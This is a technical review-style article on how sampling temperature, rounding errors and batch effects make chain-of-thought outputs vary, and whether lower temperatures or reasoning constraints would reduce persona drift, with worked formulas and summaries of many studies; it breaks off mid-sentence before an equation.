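# Non-determinism in long chain-of-thought reasoning, and whether temperature settings and reasoning constraints limit persona drift

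## Sampling temperature, chains of thought and persona drift

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most systems choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on every run. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. Models that write a long chain of thought, the working text before a final answer, make thousands of such choices, which gives two runs many chances to diverge. Researchers have also found that the character a model presents can change over a long conversation, which they call persona drift. If random differences in the reasoning affect the character, then a lower temperature or tighter limits on the reasoning should keep it steadier. Whether this holds depends on what temperature changes in the model's output and what kind of change persona drift is.

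### From token scores to a choice

At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, after dividing each of them by the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. Their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8% at T = 1, and 68%, 30% and 2% at T = 0.6. The ranking stays the same at any temperature above zero, but the ratios change. The top token is about 7 times as likely as the bottom one at T = 1 and 28 times as likely at T = 0.6, while its ratio to the second token only grows from 1.6 to 2.3. Lowering the temperature therefore makes unlikely tokens much rarer but has much less effect on the choice between two plausible ones. Some of these close choices occur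 at forking tokens, where the token chosen may change the direction of the reasoning.

As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. The formula is undefined at zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. In principle, greedy decoding produces the same text every time, but rounding errors can change which token is picked when the top scores are nearly equal.

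*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second common setting, top-p or nucleus sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to sum to one, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9 in the example at T = 1, the first two tokens reach 92%, so the third drops out and the other two rise to 62% and 38%. The set shrinks to a single token where the model's probabilities are sharply peaked and grows to hundreds where they are flat. Many experiments use both temperature and top-p, so reporting the temperature alone describes only part of the sampling.

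### Why each token conditions the rest

Language models of this kind break the probability of a text into a product, working from left to right:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each sampled token, including those in a chain of thought, joins the context from which the model computes scores for the next token. If the third sentence of a trace assumes that a variable is positive, that assumption is part of the input to every later sentence and to the final answer. The model can write a correction later, but the original sentence stays in the context unless something outside the model removes it.

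Small chances of sampling a token other than the most likely one add up over a long chain of thought. If a model's top token had a probability of 99.9% at every step, 37% of 1,000-token runs would follow the top choice throughout, and fewer than 1% of 5,000-token runs would. Many departures only swap one synonym for another and leave the argument intact, so the number of places where two traces differ is a poor guide to how much their conclusions differ.

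Conditioning on earlier text can also cause problems without any randomness. Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition, so decoding methods that search for the most probable text fall into loops. Here the model's own output pushes it in one consistent direction, and a lower temperature would not remove that push.

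### Personas and persona drift

A persona is the character a model presents. After its initial training, a model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, and developers then train it further to play one of them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) calls this character the "AI Assistant", describes it as helpful, honest and harmless, and treats it as the model's default persona. A user or a company can assign another persona through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

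Persona drift is a systematic move away from the intended persona as a conversation or reasoning trace grows. Papers differ on which persona is the intended one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measures drift from the personality the provider specified, while *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the term for divergence from an assigned role. If a model starts as a gruff ship's captain and slides back into the polite assistant, it has drifted by the second definition but returned to the intended persona by the first.

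Neither usage requires a belief that the model has an inner self. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) define drift as an observable change in how a model responds relative to matched reference contexts, and they explicitly make no assumption about a persistent identity. They also found that the change can be present at the earliest point they measured in a long coding session and then persist without growing. The term "drift" therefore covers early, lasting changes as well as gradual ones.

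*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the study that later papers cite most often for persona drift. The researchers set two copies of the same chatbot talking to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply only in French, and the other to sound joyful. To test the first copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a fixed probe question and regenerated the reply. A short program then scored the reply between 0 and 1 for compliance, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. The benchmark had 100 system prompts. Averaged over 200 conversations on LLaMA2-chat-70B, compliance fell within the eight rounds, and the tested copy gradually began to follow its partner's instruction as well.

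Li and colleagues call this instruction drift, which is a more accurate label than the later "persona drift". Only one of their five prompt categories concerned the chatbot's character. The others covered multiple-choice responses, answer formats, memorised facts and languages. The result shows that models drift from standing instructions in general, including personas.

Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as a cause. A transformer (the standard architecture of these models) weights all earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and attention decay is a fall in the share of that weight given to the system prompt. In one attention unit of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations, they found that the share stayed roughly flat while the model produced a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They noted that this showed only that attention decay and drift occur together.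 They then built a correction, split-softmax, which increases the prompt's share by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5, for example, turns a share of 0.25 into 0.5. For a given loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax kept compliance at least as high as two rival methods did, although repeating the system prompt worked better late in the conversation. This gives the hypothesis some support but does not settle it, since extra weight on an instruction might improve compliance whatever had weakened it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published two years later, still describes attention decay as a hypothesised contributor.

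The flat stretches within a reply suggest that a model's own text weakens the system prompt's influence less than a conversation partner's text does. If this also held for today's reasoning models, a long chain of thought would cause less persona drift than an equally long dialogue. But LLaMA2-7B had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, shorter than many single reasoning traces today, so applying the result to current models is a large extrapolation. Li and colleagues generated their conversations at temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.9. They did not compare temperatures, so the study can't show whether a lower one would have slowed the decline.

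### Three kinds of instability

Papers use "drift" and "instability" for at least three things. Run-to-run variation is the difference between outputs from repeated runs of the same prompt. Systematic drift is a shift in the typical output as the context grows. Sensitivity to wording or order is a change in output when someone rephrases or reorders questions without changing their meaning.

The word "drift" causes confusion because it has more than one meaning. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" to mean variation between runs, with no conversation involved. Nicholson ran identical prompts repeatedly and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this fraction was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, rising to 0.57 and 0.27 when the prompts were slightly reworded.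 At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both models even with identical prompts. Temperature therefore has a large effect on whether two answers match word for word. However, the measure counts any difference in phrasing as a new answer and doesn't compare answers with a reference persona, so it doesn't show whether a model's persona has drifted.

Noise, prompt sensitivity and drift need separate tests. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends running fixed inputs several times to estimate noise, and assessing sensitivity separately by altering the prompt, for instance with random spaces, swapped letters or a paraphrase. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) likewise uses "sensitivity" only for changes in output when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Testing for drift also requires comparing responses to the same probe with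 and without the accumulated context.

An experiment outside the study of personas shows that a model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong or sensitive to phrasing. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times for a list of the top 20 genes. In a task built around borderline cases, every model returned the same list on every run. Gemini's list matched the statistical reference exactly, GPT-5.2's overlapped with it by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's did not overlap with it at all. Riasat then compared two similar wordings of a ranking request. Claude's lists were identical under both, while GPT-5.2's overlapped by 0.74 and Gemini's by only 0.08. Because one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, Gemini's result is an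 upper estimate of its sensitivity to wording alone.

### What removing variation can achieve

The same separation has an exact form for anything that researchers can score. Suppose a persona calls for a score of t on some trait, and repeated runs give scores X with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average squared distance from the target is then

E[(X − t)²] = (μ − t)² + σ²

The formula follows from writing X − t as (X − μ) + (μ − t) and squaring, because the cross term averages to zero. The first term on the right measures systematic drift and the second measures run-to-run variation. If the target is 4 on a five-point scale, the mean has slid to 3.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the total is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73. A method that removed all the variation and changed nothing else would cut the total only to 0.64, and the model would score 3.2 every time. If the mean had stayed at 3.9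 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same method would have cut the total from 0.65 to 0.01.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this kind of split to the errors of reasoning models. They took a fixed model, drew at least 30 samples for most questions, and computed the share of the total error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. In the first persona example above, that share would be 12%. When they averaged the answer probabilities from several samples of OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, while the systematic error did not change. Their method needs a known right answer, because systematic error is defined relative to a target. They had no target for open-ended questions about safety, so they could report only how widely the answers varied. Work on personas often faces the same difficulty,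 because few developers have specified what their assistant should score on any trait.

So far, the stabilising method in the example has left the mean unchanged, but changing the temperature can shift it. Suppose the three tokens from the earlier example are the ratings 3, 4 and 5 on a questionnaire. Their scores are still 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and the target is still 4.

| Temperature | Mean rating | Variance | Mean squared distance from 4 |
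|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.50 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 3.34 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 0 (greedy) | 3.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the temperature falls, the answers become more uniform and, on average, further from the intended persona. Whether this distance grows or shrinks depends on which answer scores highest. If 4 had scored highest, greedy decoding would have reduced the distance to zero.

Measurements on real models are mixed. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As temperature rose, Neuroticism scores tended to fall (a correlation of −0.59) and Extraversion scores tended to rise (0.50), while the other three traits showed no significant relation to temperature. They collected one reply per item at each setting, pooled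 all six models, and describe the analysis as exploratory. A high temperature flattens the probabilities of the five possible answers, which by itself tends to pull the average score towards the middle of the scale. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) reports much smaller shifts for Llama 2. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, its mean scores for Neuroticism, Extraversion and Openness moved by at most 0.17 points on a five-point scale, whereas rewording the instructions moved them by up to 0.29. Temperature can evidently shift mean scores in some models, but neither study supports a general rule about the direction.

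### The claim to be tested

The proposal that a lower temperature or a constrained chain of thought will keep a persona stable depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

There is already some evidence that longer reasoning increases the divergence between runs. When Hägele and colleagues divided the samples for each question at the median reasoning length, the longer half showed markedly higher error-incoherence at similar accuracy, so the difficulty of the question cannot be the whole explanation. However, their measure is a ratio that also rises when systematic error shrinks. And when they deliberately lengthened reasoning by raising the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model they tested except Claude Sonnet 4.

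For temperature to cause persona drift through the reasoning, differences in the reasoning must also change the persona. Two traces can reach opposite answers to a physics problem in the same courteous voice, while a cautious assistant and a reckless one can give identical answers. An experiment has to score the reasoning and the persona on the same runs to connect them. It also has to show whether the typical persona changes or only the variation around it increases.

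Finally, temperature or reasoning-path constraints have to prevent the change. Reasoning-path constraints include any method that restricts what a trace contains or how it proceeds, whether by prompting, editing or training. Testing for prevention requires comparing the same model in the same context with and without the intervention, to see whether the mean of its outputs stays near the intended persona as the context grows. A narrower spread of outputs is not sufficient evidence, because a model can consistently express the wrong persona.

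## Different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy, ordinary servers still produce different texts for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They turned the model's reasoning mode off and generated 1,000 tokens per run. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

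All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs produced at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variation came from later differences among the other 992.

### How a rounding error changes a word

A computer stores each value with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

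Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same total.

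Thinking Machines Lab traces the variation in answers at temperature zero to the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. A model's token scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many cores. The lab disputes a common explanation that the answers vary because these cores finish in an unpredictable order. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

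Batch size affects how the software divides the work. With many requests, each core can compute whole sums. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum across several cores and add up the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Since batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, a user who sends the same prompt twice can get slightly different scores.

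Factors other than batch size can also cause different answers. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller Qwen model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with one request in the batch, and repeated runs still gave different texts. The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention routine. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step is enough to change the rest of a text.

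Most rounding errors don't change the output, because greedy decoding depends only on which token scores highest. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves for a simplified case that if the noise at each step is too small to change the top token, the written chain of thought stays exactly the same, since only the chosen token passes to the next step. Real systems also store internal values from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and those values carry rounding errors forward. The proof explains why near-ties matter so much, but it doesn't rule out a slower build-up of error.

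### Removing the effect of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, an ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 stored positions into four groups of 250 one time and a different number of groups the next, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, which leaves 232 in the last group. With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

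The new kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the researchers improved the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

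Later tests under heavier and more varied traffic found much larger slowdowns. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the time per output token at 1.6 to 6.3 times normal in SGLang's deterministic mode, and at 2.8 to 10.3 times normal in the deterministic mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which adding a single request that needed determinism to a batch of ordinary requests forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

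vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the program's documentation page, still labels the feature as beta. Users switch it on with one environment variable. It works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have verified it on a list of models that includes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The page warns that it may reduce performance.

Newer designs avoid much of the slowdown. Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which ones the software selects, so each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to a fixed shape and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Detent's guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, model and settings, so the same prompt could still produce different text on another machine. People who use a hosted model usually can't control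 any of this, and some providers no longer let them set the temperature of reasoning models either.

Repeatable output does not require a low temperature. SGLang's deterministic mode lets users attach a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, to each request. The same prompt and seed then give the same text even at temperatures above zero, such as 1. Without this mode, the same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero.

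### Why reasoning models diverge more

Yuan and colleagues tested how much these effects matter for models that write long chains of thought. They compared two reasoning models with two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Each model answered every question by greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP16 is a 16-bit format that is more precise than BF16 but covers a narrower range of values.

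| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Response length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The abstract describes the first row as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but 9.15 points is a standard deviation. With 12 set-ups, this means the best and worst accuracies were at least 17 points apart. The benchmark's small size exaggerates the problem, since one AIME question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. The comparison of response lengths also needs some caution, because the reasoning models could write up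 to 32,768 tokens and the chat models only 2,048.

The texts varied far more than the MATH500 accuracy suggests. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced at least two different texts across the set-ups for over 90% of the MATH500 questions, compared with 2.2% in FP32. When texts diverged in FP32, they usually did so much later than in BF16.

Long chains of thought are more likely to differ between runs partly because each token adds another small chance of a change, as it does with random sampling. If rounding changed one token in every 10,000 on average, a 300-token reply would stay the same 97% of the time, but a 20,000-token trace would do so only 14% of the time.

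Near-ties also seem to be more common in reasoning models, where Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the two most likely tokens was often minimal. In one example, a set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The first pair of probabilities implies a gap of 0.125 between the tokens' scores, the same size as the rounding step that changed Qi and colleagues' text.

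FP32 removes nearly all of this variation, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. With LayerCast, outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 questions, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

Averaging over random samples also gave a steadier accuracy figure than a single greedy run. At a temperature of 0.7, Yuan and colleagues averaged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME accuracy over 16 runs in each of six BF16 set-ups. The averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which fell to 0.4 with 64 runs. The greedy standard deviation of 9.15 points is much larger, though the comparison is approximate because it comes from 12 set-ups. Many runs at an ordinary temperature show how a model typically behaves better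 than one run at zero does, which is also why benchmarks such as ReasonBENCH repeat each task.

### Changing only the number format

Rounding can change the output even when the GPU and the batch stay the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in the BF16 and FP16 number formats. Repeated runs in one format gave identical text, but switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

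The main test case was TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two formats produced different texts on 59 questions. At the first differing token, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied. At comparable points in the 41 matching texts, the median gap was 5.9. The total rounding error inside the network was about the same in both groups, so whether the text changed depended on the size of the gap.

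The researchers therefore recalculated the final scores in FP32 only when the top two were within 0.001 of each other, which happened at about 1% of steps. The share of matching texts rose from 41% to 63%, and generation took less than 4% longer. Recalculating at every step was slower. It also produced slightly fewer matches, at 60%, because it changed texts that would otherwise have matched.

The remedy doesn't work everywhere. The gain was 36 percentage points on Llama-3.2-3B but only 3 on Qwen2.5-3B in the main hardware set-up, and it disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more. Even for TinyLlama, 29 of the 59 diverging texts split at a point where the gap was above the threshold. Du and colleagues attribute these cases to error built up earlier, the possibility that the proof about harmless noise doesn't cover.

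They also tried multiplying all the scores by a constant before choosing a token, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. This made no difference to greedy decoding because it doesn't change their ranking.

Du and colleagues report that agreement between formats was 10 to 15 percentage points lower for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned models of the same size. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, Du and colleagues report that the two instruction-tuned models, both Qwen models, diverged on every prompt. That would mean their agreement was zero, so the reasoning models could not have had less. The figures presumably come from different set-ups.

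### Which kind of stability a persona needs

Identical output helps developers find bugs. It also matters in reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them. If the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities, training can fail. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, the model's reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software but reached 0.84 when both programs produced identical numbers.

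*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism is nevertheless the wrong default goal, because a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers and a single fixed answer hides the rest of that distribution. A model that passes a safety test under greedy decoding may still produce a dangerous answer in a small share of sampled runs. The paper also reports that reasoning methods that compare several sampled solutions become less accurate when every solution has to follow the same path.

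These objections are strong against judging a model by one greedy run, but much weaker against batch-invariant software. With that software and seeded sampling, a researcher can draw 1,000 different answers, study their distribution, and reproduce any one exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental rounding effects, but most of their argument is about losing deliberate sampling.

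Their paper is more useful for its distinction between three goals. Bitwise determinism means every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means individual answers may vary, but each kind of answer appears equally often across seeds, hardware and batches. Semantic stability means the meaning or result stays the same even if the wording changes.

The meaning of a response is often much more stable than its wording. Xin and colleagues gave the 1,319 GSM8K test questions to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 questions, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 questions and the final answer on 16.

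Weaker models can be less stable when numerical precision changes. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between BF16 and FP16, 19 of 100 GSM8K answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other. Qwen was given bare prompts, whereas Llama-3.2-3B, given its usual prompt format, scored 66% and changed on only 2% of questions. A model with no clear preference between answers may switch between them more easily, although two models are too few to establish that.

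None of these studies measured the effect of rounding on a model's persona. Their results on answers suggest that the effect would be small where the model strongly favours one behaviour. It could be larger where two behaviours are almost equally likely, such as refusing a request and complying with it.

A persona can be stable without producing identical outputs, just as a patient tutor can explain the same sum in two different ways. Bitwise determinism also doesn't guarantee a stable persona, because it ensures the same output only when the entire input is the same, and by the fortieth turn of a conversation the input includes the 39 previous turns.

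A consistent persona requires semantic stability, if "meaning" includes tone, values and manner as well as the answer. It also requires a stable distribution, because a character that breaks once in 1,000 replies is different from one that breaks once in ten, and a single run can't distinguish them. But Joshi and colleagues define both goals for repeats or slight variations of one prompt. Persona drift happens as the context grows, so a model could meet all three goals at every turn and still drift in the same way in every conversation.

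Deterministic software can still help researchers study that drift. If they run a conversation twice with the same seed and change only one instruction, any difference in the replies must come from the instruction and not from server load. But they would need to repeat the comparison with many seeds to find out whether the instruction changes the model's usual character or only that conversation.

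## Where repeated chains of thought part, and what reduces the variation

Two runs of the same prompt can only part where the model gives more than one next token a real chance. Token entropy measures how open that choice is. At position t it is

Hₜ = − Σⱼ pₜⱼ log pₜⱼ

where pₜⱼ is the probability of token j after the division by temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, a 99/1 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.06, a 90/10 choice 0.33 and a 50/50 choice 0.69. Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy. In the three-token example used earlier, with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, it falls from 0.88 at T = 1 to 0.71 at T = 0.6.

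Entropy is measured at each position in the text and depends on everything before it. For example, the word "wait" can be almost certain at one point in a trace and one of a dozen plausible next words at another.

### A minority of uncertain tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while reasoning about the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at a temperature of 1. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was practically certain of them. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a choice between two tokens must be 60/40 or closer to reach that level. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the 60% of tokens that have the lowest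 entropy adding almost nothing to the total.

The uncertain tokens tend to be words that connect one step of an argument to the next. Wang, Yu and colleagues found "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume" among the frequent tokens with the highest average entropy. Those with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because continuing a trace with "however" may take the reasoning in a different direction than continuing it with "thus".

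A low-entropy token can still be wrong. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports similar lists of words but also shows some low-entropy tokens that were confident mistakes. A model will repeat such a mistake on nearly every run, and lowering the temperature makes it even more likely to do so.

Most of this pattern is in place before a model learns to reason at length. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that a program could mark. Afterwards, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were ones the base model had also been unsure about. The useful learning also seems to happen at the forks. When the researchers updated Qwen3-32B using only the top 20% of tokens by entropy, it scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when they used every token. The 8-billion-parameter model performed almost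 equally well with either method, but markedly worse when trained only on the other 80% of tokens.

### Separate temperatures for forks and other tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested whether these tokens act as forks by giving them their own temperature. At each step, the software computed the entropy and sampled at one temperature if it was above 0.672 and at another if it was not. In one series of runs on the AIME problems, the researchers kept ordinary tokens at a temperature of 1 and varied the temperature of the forking tokens. In a second series, they did the reverse.

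The paper plots the scores as two curves and uses them to draw conclusions about the direction of the effects. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for other tokens. Raising it moderately for forking tokens improved accuracy, but raising it for other tokens could make the model write nonsense.

The experiment measured accuracy, not how much the runs differed, but its results suggest a trade-off. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy most at the tokens where it would do most to keep runs from diverging. Looping may explain some of that loss.

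Lowering the temperature only for ordinary tokens would avoid much of the downside and nearly eliminate stray slips. Two runs would still diverge at the first fork, such as a "however". To see the effect on ordinary tokens, suppose the top token has a probability of 99.9% and a single rival has the rest. At T = 0.6, the top token's probability rises to 99.999%. Over 1,000 such tokens, the chance of always choosing the top token rises from 37% to 99%.

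### How often two runs agree

The effect of temperature on a fork is easy to calculate. If a fork has two branches with probabilities p and 1 − p, two independent runs take the same branch with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

At a fork where the model takes one branch 90% of the time and another 10%, two runs take the same branch with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. If a trace contains 20 forks like this, two runs agree at all of them with probability 0.82²⁰, or about 2%.

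At T = 0.6, the odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to the power 1/0.6, or about 39 to 1, so the more likely branch has a probability of 97.5%. Two runs agree at one fork 95% of the time and at all 20 forks about 37% of the time, which is nearly 20 times as often as at T = 1.

Lowering the temperature helps much less when the choice is closer. At a 60/40 fork, two runs agree 52% of the time at T = 1 and 55% at T = 0.6, and at either setting they almost never agree at all of 20 such forks. These closer choices matter because a 90/10 fork has an entropy of only 0.33, about half the threshold Wang, Yu and colleagues used to identify forking tokens. When only two tokens compete, a fork must be 60/40 or closer to meet that threshold. If a fifth of the tokens in a 10,000-token trace are that uncertain, no commonly used temperature above zero will make two runs match word for word.

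Two runs can reach the same answer by different routes. One trace might solve an equation by factoring and another by the quadratic formula. Xin and colleagues also found that changes in wording caused by rounding errors usually leave the answer unchanged. The calculation therefore gives a lower limit on how often two runs agree on what matters. How far the true rate exceeds that limit depends on how many of the forks change something that matters.

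### Whether high entropy marks a real fork

Most high-entropy tokens may not be real forks. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for planning directly. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. These phrases express moves such as "let's try a different approach", and any token inside one counts as a planning token.

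More than half of the planning tokens had high entropy, but they made up fewer than 10% of all high-entropy tokens. The researchers suggest that many of the others vary the phrasing or the way a calculation is set out without changing the plan. However, their list of planning phrases is deliberately short and contains only common ones. An unusual but decisive step, or a single number that makes a proof go wrong, would not count as planning, so the share of high-entropy tokens that are consequential could be well above 10%.

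The figure greatly changes the earlier calculation. If only two of the 20 forks at 90/10 affect the plan, two runs agree at both forks 67% of the time at T = 1 and 90% at T = 0.6.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that variety in wording and variety in strategy can move in opposite directions. During reinforcement learning, average token entropy often fell because the models' predictions for routine steps became more certain, while the Qwen models used a wider range of planning phrases. Someone who measured only token entropy would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning was becoming more uniform.

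Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, object to entropy for a related reason. A model may hesitate between "company" and "company's", which gives high entropy although nothing depends on the choice. They propose to test forks by trying the alternatives:

1. Pick the positions with the highest entropy in a finished response.
2. At each one, replace the token with one of its most likely alternatives.
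3. Let the model continue from there several times.
4. Count how many continuations end in a different final answer from the original response.
5. Call the position a fork if, for any alternative, that share exceeds a set threshold.

They used the method on models deciding whether two figures in a company's financial documents referred to the same fact. In a model trained first on reasoning written by people, the forks were often words that settled the question, such as "different", "not" and "annual". In models trained in other ways, they were more often general connecting words such as "but", "if" and "because". Where the forks occur in the same task can therefore depend on how the model was trained.

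Trying alternative tokens is a better test of a fork than entropy alone, because it measures how changing the token affects the result. Pang and colleagues' version has two weaknesses. It starts from the most uncertain positions, so it can't find consequential tokens to which the model assigned a fairly high probability. It also doesn't compare the results with several continuations from the original token. If the answer remains uncertain throughout the chain, many continuations will end differently whichever token comes first, and the method will count forks that aren't there. Researchers could fix the second weakness by adding those continuations, and they could study character by scoring each continuation's persona instead of its answer.

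In September 2026, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, showed how to separate the uncertainty at a position into parts. They drew up a list of 71 connecting words, together with formatting tokens, and called this the scaffold. All other tokens count as content. If s is the probability that the next token belongs to the scaffold, the entropy splits exactly:

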